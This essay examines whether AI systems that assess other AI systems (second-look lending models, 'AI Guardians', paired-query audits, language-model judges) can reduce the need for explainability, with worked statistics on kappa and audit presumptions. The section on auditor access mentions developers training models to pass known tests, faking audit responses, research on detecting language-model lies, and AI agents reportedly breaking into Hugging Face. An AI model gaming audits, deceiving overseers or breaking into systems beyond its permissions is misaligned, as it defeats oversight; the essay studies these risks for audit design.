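# Can AI Systems Be Trusted to Assess Other AI Systems, and Does That Weaken the Case for Explainability?

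## One AI judging another, and what explanations are for

Many organisations now use one AI system to check another. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce its own, may grade another language model's answers. An AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, may investigate how a model behaves before a company releases it. People hand over the checking because the outputs are too many to read or too hard for them to judge. This practice bears on an older worry that nobody can explain why AI systems produce the outputs they do. If one AI system can tell another's good outputs from its bad ones, people may not need those explanations.

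Consumer lending offers a simple case. A bank uses a scoring model to estimate how likely each applicant is to default, and turns down those whose scores miss its cut-off. Some banks then run a "second look" model on only the refused applicants and lend to some of them. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests new technology in finance, describes this arrangement in its *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026). The second-look model typically uses more advanced methods or newer kinds of data than the primary one. Banks like the arrangement as a cautious way to try out machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data, because the new model can only change a refusal to an approval.

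Here the primary model is the *judged system*, the AI system whose output or behaviour is being assessed. The second-look model is the *assessor*, which can be any person, program or AI system that judges another system or its output. The second-look model scores the applicant, not the primary model, but when its score leads the bank to reverse a refusal, it has in effect marked that refusal as a mistake. It can catch only mistaken refusals because, as FinRegLab points out, a model that scores only refused applicants cannot screen out approved applicants who will fail to repay.

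The second-look model performs a form of *outcome assessment*, which means judging a system by what it produces or does, without examining how it got there. The most direct form would be to wait and see who repays, but refused applicants have no loan to repay. Other forms don't require waiting. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of language models that decide mortgage applications, compares pairs of applications with identical finances, one set in a minority neighbourhood and the other in a White one. It compares the decisions using McNemar's test, which looks only at pairs where the two decisions differ and checks whether they differ in one direction more often than expected by chance. It then compares the reasons the models gave for refusing, coded under nine standard headings. Although these reasons look like explanations, the audit treats them as more output, since checking whether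 they differ between the two versions doesn't require knowing how the model arrived at either.

An *explanation* is an account of why a system produced a given output, in a form a person can use. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender telling an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and would have granted it at £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation because it names a change to the facts that would have changed the result. It doesn't describe the inside of the model, which Wachter and colleagues consider an advantage because a modern model may have millions of interacting variables that no layperson could follow.

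A program typically finds such a counterfactual by making small changes to the application, rerunning the model and looking for a version that gets the loan. The mortgage audit does nearly the same thing with its pairs. An auditor uses the comparison to judge the model, while an applicant uses it to understand a refusal. So outcome assessment and explanation are less distinct than their definitions suggest, and at least for counterfactuals, the difference depends on what the comparison is used for.

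Adding an assessor can also add something to explain. US lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal, and FinRegLab reports that lenders disagree about which model's reasons to send when both the primary model and a second-look model have turned a person down. Many send the primary model's reasons because that model made the negative decision. Others send the second-look model's because passing it would have been enough to get the loan.

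### Opacity and explainable AI

A system is *opaque* to a person who does not know all the steps between input and output that bear on whether the output deserves belief. The idea comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Which steps are relevant can vary between people, just as one reader of a mathematical proof needs a step that another finds too trivial to write down.

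Humphreys also defined a stronger condition, essential opacity, in which the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all these elements. He thought most computer simulations were essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds a time limit to the definition of opacity, so that a process is opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot survey its steps in time. A model may then be opaque to a loan officer with a queue of applicants even if a patient researcher could eventually work it out.

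Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person, so the same system can be opaque to one person and not to another. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applies this to a loan model. A bank teller needs to know what to type into the income field and which output to pass on. The engineer who maintains the model needs to know the variables that turn that input into the output, and a list of those would not help the teller. Opacity can also have causes other than complexity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists restricted access as one source, and FinRegLab finds that firms selling credit models differ widely in how much they will tell the banks that buy them.

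The idea of an AI assessor is appealing partly because a model's opacity is relative to whoever is examining it. Humphreys wrote of a "cognitive agent", and if an AI system can be one, a model that is opaque to every human might be less opaque to another AI. The people who rely on the assessor's verdict would still not know the model's steps.

*Explainable AI* covers two quite different strategies for producing explanations. One is to build a model that people can understand from the start, such as a scorecard that adds points for each fact about an applicant. Some lenders limit a model's structure and inputs for this purpose and call the result "inherently interpretable", though FinRegLab warns that the mathematics can still be complex enough to need careful testing. The other strategy is to leave an opaque model unchanged and analyse it afterwards ("post hoc"). According to *A Step Towards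 Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), the usual techniques either fit a simpler stand-in model or measure how much each input contributed to a prediction. SHAP and LIME are well-known post hoc tools.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that explanations produced afterwards come from a separate mechanism, which approximates the system's outputs but doesn't describe how the system reasons. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that people should use an interpretable model from the start for high-stakes decisions. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) responds with a measurement. Its opaque model scored 0.917 on a scale where 1 means that the model ranks every positive case above every negative one and 0.5 is guessing. An interpretable model scored 0.900, and a predictor rebuilt from SHAP's explanations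 of the opaque model scored 0.895. The paper argues from these figures that a lender could keep the more accurate model and lose little of what the interpretable one would have shown.

This dispute matters for AI assessors because nobody would need a substitute for explanation if an interpretable model performed equally well. Interpretable models may sometimes do so on tabular data, such as credit records. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* contrasts such data with images and natural language, where the trade-off between performance and interpretability is harder to avoid. Language models, which do much of the new assessing, face this harder trade-off because they work with natural language.

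### What people want explanations for

The international standards body ISO (2025) organizes its technical specification on explainability around the objectives of the people involved. That is a good place to start, because a single refused loan can lead to at least five different demands for explanation.

- Grounds for believing an output. An examiner may want to see that a score rests on facts that have something to do with repayment. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, treat this as part of justifying the use of a model as a whole, a job in which experts test the model and the public receives their assurance.
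- Finding and repairing faults. Knowing that an output is wrong does not tell an engineer what to fix. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, describes a prototype at the Austrian bank Erste in which a language model checks loan files, prepared by staff, against 36 rules and writes a justification for each verdict. In one case the model recognised that a known exception to policy applied, yet marked the rule "compliant" because the file already disclosed the exception. The bare verdict would have looked like an oversight. What needed repair was the model's use of the label.
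- Contesting a decision. Huang and Grote define contestability as the provision of information that people can use as a basis for demanding that a decision about them be revoked. The information does not have to prove an error. It has to show a serious enough possibility of one to set off a review.
- Learning what to change to get another result, which the literature calls recourse. Advice of this kind must concern things a person can alter. A job applicant who hears that being three years younger would have secured an interview has learned nothing useful for next time, and may have excellent grounds for a complaint.
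- Fixing responsibility. When a decision does harm, somebody has to answer for it, and Wachter and colleagues note that legal scholars look to explanations partly to clarify liability. Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe accountability as establishing who is liable for decisions based on a system's output, once an audit has found that the system complies with the rules.

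One explanation will rarely meet all of these demands. Huang and Grote observe that the counterfactuals useful for contesting a decision tend to involve race, age and other features that people cannot change at will, so few of them are also useful for recourse. Someone asking what to change assumes the decision is sound and wants the institution's help, whereas someone contesting it suspects an error that the institution may prefer to keep quiet. Both are asking about one decision, but the reasons to believe a model's outputs usually come from its record over many decisions.

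### The argument in a strong and a weak form

The case for doing without explanations begins with that record. One version of this case is computational reliabilism, a theory by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek that Schmidt and Blatt (2026) set out and amend in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*. On this view, a person may justifiably believe the result of an opaque system if the system in fact tends to produce true results and the person can give reasons for thinking so. The reasons can come from verification and validation, robustness tests, the system's history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Most of these sources lie outside the system's inner workings.

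Machine learning developers ordinarily follow the same logic. They run a model on test cases with known answers and use its error rate there to estimate its error rate in use. The estimate holds if the test set is large enough and new cases resemble the test cases. Huang and Grote remark that establishing reliability this way makes a model's opacity "epistemically irrelevant", but they limit this claim to reliability and don't extend it to contesting decisions. If an AI assessor does the testing, the strong form of the argument is as follows.

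1. People need explanations of an AI system's outputs only in order to know whether to rely on them.
2. To know whether to rely on the outputs, it is enough to know how often they are right, and outcome assessment can establish that.
3. An AI assessor can carry out the outcome assessment well enough, even where the outputs are too many or too difficult for people to check.
4. So people can know whether to rely on an AI system without an explanation of its outputs.
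5. So AI auditing makes explanation unnecessary.

The weak form asks for less at each point.

1. One of the things people want explanations for is to know whether to rely on an AI system's outputs.
2. For some systems and some uses, outcome assessment by an AI assessor can tell them that.
3. So in those uses AI auditing reduces the need for explanation, and leaves untouched whatever need arises from other purposes.

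A person could accept every claim about how good AI assessors are and still reject the first premise of the strong form by pointing to the other four purposes of explanation. The weak form doesn't depend on that premise. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) takes a similar position to the weak form. It defines auditability as a capacity for independent evaluation that a system can have whether or not anyone can explain it, but still calls explainability a critical contributor to effective audits. Schmidt and Blatt likewise expect that people can sometimes do without explanation when an opaque system is reliable and useful, but doubt that they can in many sensitive cases.

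Moving from a success rate to reliance also requires care in both forms. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the rate a system must reach depends on what is morally at stake in its use, so no single rate suits every case. They add that the person reading the output is part of the process. If a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits would look again. The same output can therefore lead to a reliable or an unreliable belief, depending on who reads it. This also applies to an AI assessor's verdicts, since people read those too.

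Critics raise two objections to both forms. First, the assessor is as opaque as the system it judges, so relying on its verdict only moves the problem and may be circular. Second, nobody has said who gave the assessor the authority to judge, and accuracy alone may not establish that authority.

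## The proposal to audit AI with AI instead of explaining it

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued in 2016 that AI would need other AI to check it. They published the idea in a magazine article, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, and at greater length in a law review article, *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016), which proposed dividing AI programs into two categories. Operational programs would drive cars and grant loans, and oversight programs, which they called "AI Guardians", would check that the operational ones stayed within the law.

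They gave three reasons why people could not do this checking unaided. Operational systems keep learning after release, so a self-driving car that passed its tests may later learn to speed from the drivers around it. The systems are also opaque, so a programmer called as an expert witness could not find the source of a bias by reading one. Finally, the systems act on their own, as when an emergency brake stops a car against its driver's wishes.

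The first reason now holds only in part. Developers usually freeze a language model's internal settings before releasing it, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers keep adjusting models and the software around them, so an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

### What the guardians would do

The Etzionis described five kinds of guardian:

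- An interrogator finds out why something happened. If a company's drones keep crashing, it would determine whether the cause was sabotage, a design flaw or a fault in the AI that flies them.
- An auditor reviews a system's decisions. It might check whether financial planning software steers customers towards products that earn its developers money.
- A monitor watches a system as it runs. In a self-driving car it would keep checking the speed limit and the distance to other cars.
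- An enforcer acts on violations. It would warn a military contractor whose computers had suffered repeated hacking, and if the contractor ignored the warnings, it would alert the contractor's clients or suspend its security clearance.
- An ethics bot infers a person's moral preferences from records of their behaviour and passes them on to the machines that person owns. It might tell an investment program to buy only socially responsible companies.

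These jobs differ in how much explanation they require. A monitor needs only the car's speed and the speed limit, but an interrogator has to produce an explanation. *Keeping AI Legal* gives the example of a bank that told its software supplier not to use race, or any stand-in for race such as zip code. The program still rejected African American applicants whose credit scores were as good as those of white applicants it approved. A court can establish the discrimination from the decisions alone, but to settle liability it must also know whether the bank secretly asked for race to count or the program learned to use it from the data. The 2016 proposal therefore still required explanations, but it called for AI to produce them.

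The Etzionis thought a guardian could be less intelligent than the system it oversees. They compared it to a household circuit breaker, which is reliable though much simpler than the electrical system it protects, and which a person can trip in an emergency. The comparison suits the monitor, which checks a measurable quantity against a limit, but not the interrogator, because a circuit breaker cuts the current without identifying which appliance was at fault. In *Keeping AI Legal*, they also expected guardians to grow smarter as operational programs improve, which requires more than a circuit breaker.

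The magazine article gives the final say over AI systems, including the guardians, to the people who build and use them, because they will be held responsible for them. It also calls for every system to have an off switch. In the law review, Etzioni and Etzioni admit that they have "no new answer" to the old question of who will guard the guardians, and offer the off switch as the best answer available for now. A driver could not override the car's monitor while driving, but could always stop the car. An off switch gives people control over a guardian but doesn't help them decide when to use it. Someone who cannot tell whether the loan program discriminates may be no better able to tell whether the interrogator is right about it.

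### Auditable AI

Oren Etzioni returned to the subject with Michael Li in a 2019 *Wired* article, *High-Stakes AI Decisions Need to Be Automatically Audited*. They argued for "auditable AI", in which an auditor tests a system from outside by submitting hypothetical cases and comparing the results. They thought this had advantages over explainable AI but called the two complementary, so their position is closer to the weak form of the argument than to the strong one.

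The method has a precedent in the social sciences. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than identical ones with African-American-sounding names. An AI system is easier to test this way than an employer because an auditor can query it thousands of times at little cost. Cen and Alur add that querying a system does not expose its code or training data, and that the same test works on any system that takes the same inputs, even after its developer has redesigned it.

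### Ten thousand pairs of loan applications

Suppose an auditor takes 10,000 loan applications and submits each one to a bank's model twice, once with the applicant listed as a woman and once as a man. Everything else stays the same. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Approved as a man | Refused as a man |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved as a woman** | 5,920 | 80 |
| **Refused as a woman** | 220 | 3,780 |

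The decision changed in 300 pairs, or 3%. If the model always gives the same answer to the same application, the change of sex must have caused all 300 changes, because nothing else differed. A language model may answer the same application differently from one run to the next, so the auditor should also submit some identical pairs and count how many decisions change.

Most of the changes, 220 of 300, also went against women. If changes were equally likely to help or hurt women, about 150 would go each way, with a standard deviation of about 9, so 220 is about eight standard deviations above the expected number. The model approved 61.4% of the applications when the applicant was listed as a man and 60.0% when the applicant was listed as a woman, a gap of 1.4 percentage points. Given the sampling error in 10,000 applications, the gap across all applications of this kind is probably between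 1.1 and 1.7 points.

The number of changed decisions and the gap in approval rates measure different things. If the 300 changes had split evenly, the approval rates would have been identical, and an auditor comparing only those rates would have missed that sex decided 300 cases.

Whether the bank passes depends on the standard it has to meet. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test of whether a system *f* complies with a rule. For a rule about equal treatment of two groups, they define

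*g(f)* = |approval rate of group 1 − approval rate of group 2| − *η*,

where *η* is the largest gap the rule allows. The system complies if *g(f)* is zero or less. With a limit of 1 point, the bank fails. With a limit of 1.5 points, the result depends on who has to prove what. An auditor who presumes compliance cannot show that the true gap exceeds 1.5, so the bank passes. An auditor who presumes non-compliance cannot show that the gap is below 1.5, so on the same data the bank fails.

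Lawmakers can overlook this choice. New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city's rules call for enough data to make the results "statistically significant". Cen and Alur note that neither the law nor the rules specify which presumption applies. If auditors presume compliance, employers have a reason to provide as little data as possible, since a small sample rarely proves a violation.

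A model that never receives the applicant's sex will never change its decision in the paired test, but it may still disadvantage women through another fact that tends to go with sex, such as a career break. The test holds such facts fixed, so it cannot detect their effect. It also does not show whether the decisions are any good, since a model that refused every applicant would pass.

The results are even less useful for explaining one woman's refusal. The model refused 4,000 of the applications when they listed a woman, and would have approved 220 of those had they listed a man. A refused woman picked at random from this group therefore has a 5.5% chance of being someone whose sex decided the outcome. If the auditor tested her own application, she can find out whether she is one of the 220, which would give her strong grounds to contest the decision. Otherwise, she learns only that listing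 her as a man would not, by itself, have got her the loan. She still doesn't know whether the problem was her income, her debts or a clerical error, or whether the refusal was a mistake.

Cen and Alur accept this limitation and suggest a more local audit for such cases, which would amount to looking for a counterfactual explanation of her refusal.

The auditor in this example needs hardly any AI. A short program changes one field, reruns the model and counts the results, and a person can check the count, so there is little need to ask whether the auditor can be trusted. AI is more useful for choosing which cases to try. Cen and Alur point out that an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers can detect more violations without raising more false alarms. Trust becomes a serious question when the auditor has to judge whether an answer is correct, because a simple count can't replace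 that judgement.

### Rudin's alternative

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that the mistake is choosing an opaque model in the first place when an institution's decision can seriously harm someone. With the interpretable model she prefers, people would rely less on outside tests and on explanations added afterwards.

One of her examples estimates the risk that a person leaving prison will be arrested within three years. It adds one point for each of four facts: at least two prior arrests, at least five prior arrests, a prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance, and an age of 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for an age of 40 or over. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. Sex is not on the list, so a reader can tell without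 testing 10,000 pairs that changing it alone makes no difference to the score.

Rudin denies that this clarity usually makes models less accurate. Her main comparison is with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, but she reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts new arrests equally well. Interpretability can even improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data, but being able to interpret the results led the team to correct the data and make much better predictions.

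Rudin objects that explanations added afterwards cannot be fully faithful to the model. An explanation that matched the model completely would itself be an understandable model, and people could use it instead. One that matches 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. An explanation can also match the model's predictions while using different facts to reach them. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores. Race mattered in the linear model even after accounting for age and criminal history, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and Rudin considers it entirely possible that race affects its scores only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

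This criticism applies less to paired queries. An auditor who could give COMPAS pairs of defendant profiles that differed only in race could have tested directly whether race itself changed the score, instead of inferring it from a stand-in model.

Another of Rudin's points does count against them. If the people filling in the COMPAS form get 1% of the entries wrong, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error. An auditor who tests the model on hypothetical cases will not find the wrong entry on one prisoner's form, but a prisoner who can see a five-line scorecard has a good chance of finding it.

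Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her position is strong on loans and bail, and her evidence extends to some image recognition, where researchers have built networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples and match the accuracy of the original opaque networks. Her evidence does not extend to language models that write or grade free text. Even the five-line scorecard needs some outcome assessment, because nobody can tell from reading it whether 73.1% of people who score 2 are arrested again.

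### How much access an auditor needs

If an opaque model stays in use, its auditors must decide how much access they need. The paired test needs only *black-box access*, which lets an auditor submit inputs and see outputs. *White-box access* also lets the auditor train the model further and inspect its internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while handling an input). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds *outside-the-box access*, which covers information such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

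Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. No finite number of queries can rule out a failure, and a rare one may never appear in an ordinary test set. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to behave well on it without fixing the underlying flaw. When a query does expose a problem, it gives little help in finding the cause.

They illustrate the benefit of looking inside a model with sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor worried that a model panders to users' politics could compare its answers to conservatives and liberals. With inside access, the auditor could also train a small program to predict a user's politics from the model's activations. If it couldn't, that would be stronger evidence that the model wasn't adjusting its answers to users' politics. The same approach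 would help with the bank, since a model that never receives an applicant's sex may still infer it from other facts.

Companies resist this access because it could expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues respond that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room at the company under a confidentiality agreement. Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors already work under similar arrangements.

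Cen and Alur disagree with this less than the two titles suggest. They call black-box access the minimum an auditor should have and say it is not always enough. They prioritize access to the finished model because the same training data or method can produce many different models, so documents alone cannot show how a particular one behaves. For an audit like New York's, which compares outcomes between groups, they see no clear need for more than querying, provided the auditor knows what the test population looks like. They acknowledge that querying cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

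The remaining dispute is mostly about how much access to ask for when companies would rather give little. Cen and Alur want to know how much auditors can achieve with the access they are likely to get. Casper and colleagues worry that regulators will get used to black-box audits and that weak audits will give the public false confidence. Cen and Alur claim too much when they write that the results of querying an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how it would behave in practice, since they later list manipulation by developers as an open problem. A dishonest bank could answer the query about a woman with the model's answer for the matching man, and the paired test would then show no difference.

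Two years later, Cen and two colleagues tested almost exactly this trick. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying how far each could see into a model, how many queries it could make and how large it was. They gave these auditors three tasks:

| Task | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | More queries and a larger auditor, rather than more access |
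| Detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | Access to the model's inner layers, especially the early ones |
| Detect lies by a language model | Access to one inner layer, with modest gains from more queries and a larger auditor |

More access did not always help the auditor detect kinds of lie that were absent from its training, though using a larger auditor did. The results support Cen and Alur on measuring bias in an honest company's model, and Casper and colleagues on catching a dishonest company. The first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had built themselves, so the results may differ for a real bank's model.

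As of late November 2026, Goyal and colleagues describe the contest between auditors and companies over access as unresolved. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that competition has made AI companies more secretive, which makes black-box methods more attractive, though some developers partly publish their models. Brundage and colleagues, including Casper, call for auditors of the most advanced systems to have deep, secure access to non-public information. They define four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the first level and say the top two are not yet feasible.

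For now, auditors get inside access mainly through private contracts, and developers can influence what the auditors examine and publish. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Cen and Alur consider being able to query a model the minimum access for an audit.

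## Language models that grade chat answers

The strong form of the argument for doing without explanations requires an AI assessor that can judge outputs too numerous or too difficult for people to check. For chat answers, the assessor is usually an *AI judge*, a language model prompted or trained to score or compare another model's outputs. According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers use these judges' verdicts to compare models, to filter machine-written training data and to reward models during training.

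### From a prompt to a score

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new chatbot gives better answers than its old one. It collects 200 questions, such as how to ask a landlord for repairs, and has both chatbots answer them. For each question, a program builds a prompt containing the question, the two answers labelled A and B, and instructions on what makes an answer good and how to report the verdict. The judge model writes a reply, often a few sentences of reasons followed by "A", "B" or "tie", and the program extracts the verdict. If the new chatbot wins 110 comparisons, loses 70 and ties 20, and a tie counts as half a win, its score is 60%.

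This is outcome assessment, because the judge receives only the question and the answers. Any reasons it writes are about the merits of the answers and don't explain how either chatbot produced them.

When a judge compares answers in pairs, the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of models, since 10 models make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. The judge can instead score each answer on its own. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe both methods in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They warn that separate scores can miss small differences between two answers and may shift more than pairwise verdicts when a developer replaces the judge with another model.

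A scale with more points does not necessarily make a model's grading more precise. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), a project on answering questions about meetings, cites a test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, GPT-4's scores distinguished only three levels of quality, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. The project therefore had its own judge score answers 0, 1 or 2.

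Many judges also use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The judge can read the whole rubric at once or take one criterion at a time, which helps keep its judgment of one criterion from affecting the others. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tried both methods on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, and their main conclusions were the same either way.

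### What 80% agreement means

The practice goes back to a 2023 study in which Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on chat answers with those of human raters. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. Older automatic measures counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer, which is little use when a good answer can take many forms. GPT-4 seemed to come close to human judgement at a much lower cost.

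However, a percentage of agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often two assessors would agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose a person and an AI judge each mark the same 200 answers as pass or fail, and each passes 160, or 80%. They both pass 145 answers and both fail 25, so they agree on 170, or 85%. If they had marked at random at the same rates, both would have passed 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both would have failed 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, which is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The judge is less reliable on the answers that the person failed, passing 15 of those 40.

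Correcting for chance agreement matters in practice. On one set of chatbot replies that Rao and Callison-Burch used, a rule that gave every reply the same mark matched the human mark 60% of the time. Its kappa is zero, because chance would produce the same agreement. The three language models they tested one criterion at a time matched the human mark between 39% and 55% of the time.

### Consistent judges can be wrong

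Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. They used three sets of paired answers:

- MT-Bench, the set Zheng and colleagues introduced, has 2,391 comparisons of chat answers with expert verdicts on which answer is better.
- JudgeBench has 350 items, with labels based on which answer is objectively correct.
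- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs made up of one answer that people chose and one that they rejected.

On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human verdict 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement can't fully explain this gap, as Norman and colleagues suggest it does, because they put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about a third, which would turn 85% into a kappa of 0.78. The raw percentage also leaves out every pair that the human called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them. If so, a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to agreement on about 65% of all pairs. The judges usually picked the same winner as the human when the human had a preference, but were much worse at identifying ties.

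The study also measured *reliability*, meaning whether a judge returns the same verdict when asked again, and *position bias*, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or second. To measure the bias, the researchers showed each pair in both orders and recorded how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. Some of the results were:

| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
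|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.19 |

Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was the most repeatable judge but also had the most position bias. Swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of the MT-Bench pairs and 37% of the JudgeBench pairs. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless, so repeatability does not establish *validity*, which is whether the verdicts measure what they are supposed to measure. Developers can limit position bias by running each comparison in both orders and counting a reversal as a tie, though this doubles the number of model calls. It makes little difference for the strongest judges, since swapping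 the answers changed Claude Opus 4.6's verdict on only 4% of MT-Bench pairs and 2% of JudgeBench pairs.

A judge's rank also depended heavily on the test. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. This is partly because the MT-Bench kappas are so close together that a small difference moves a judge several places. The tests also measure different skills, since MT-Bench measures how well a judge recognises the answer people prefer and JudgeBench how well it recognises the correct one. A developer who picks a judge for its MT-Bench score may therefore get one that is poor at checking mathematics.

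Length bias, a preference for longer answers whatever their quality, was a common complaint about earlier judges but had almost disappeared in this study. The correlation between the difference in the answers' length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. The researchers caution that they used only one prompt template. They also turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the same models might judge differently with it on.

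A smaller study shows how hard it is to establish validity when the humans disagree too. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model wrote a legal assessment of each case and predicted the ruling. Three senior law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then scored the assessments for 22 cases against the Court's reasoning.

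The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that handles several raters and ordered scales. The AI judges reached 0.41 among themselves on how thoroughly the assessments covered each legal step, while the students reached only 0.09. Agreement on conciseness was low in both groups, at 0.08 for the judges and 0.11 for the students. Yet no judge's thoroughness scores closely followed the students' average, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were consistent with a shared pattern rather than with human judgement.

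That conclusion may be too harsh on the judges. The three students agreed so little that their average is a noisy measure of quality. By a rough calculation, even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.5, so GPT-5.5's 0.33 is better than it seems. The students' low agreement is partly due to the material, since they gave nearly everything a 4 or 5 out of 5. When they only had to say whether a legal step was present, they were unanimous in all but 11 of 240 cases, yet their kappa was 0.14 because almost every step was present and chance agreement was close to 100%. A low kappa can therefore result from a sample with too few failures to test the raters, as well as from poor raters.

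The students and the AI judges did agree on how three prompts ranked by the thoroughness of the resulting assessments. The AI judges would have been good enough for choosing a prompt, but not for marking an individual assessment.

The study also shows a limit of judging by results. GPT-5.4 predicted the ruling correctly in 77% to 82% of cases, but always predicting a violation would have been correct in 77%. Assessments with a correct prediction were hardly more thorough than the others. Checking only the predictions would have revealed almost nothing about the legal reasoning, which Raina and colleagues regard as the source of a court's legitimacy.

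Expert marks are expensive, and one way to choose a judge without them is to check whether it agrees with other judges. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, did this as a first step in selecting a judge for an AI coach that teaches dental hygiene students. Two judges that ran on local computers scored much like the commercial ones on six of seven measures. But one commercial judge reported invented content that none of the others reported. No dental hygiene expert had marked the answers, so nobody could tell whether that judge or the others were right. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that judges can agree and still be inaccurate, and leave the comparison with experts for later.

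### How good are the human answers?

So far this section has treated human verdicts as the standard, but people don't always have a settled opinion. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same survey question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same thing happens when people rate AI answers to provide training data. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a model on such ratings. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority view on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

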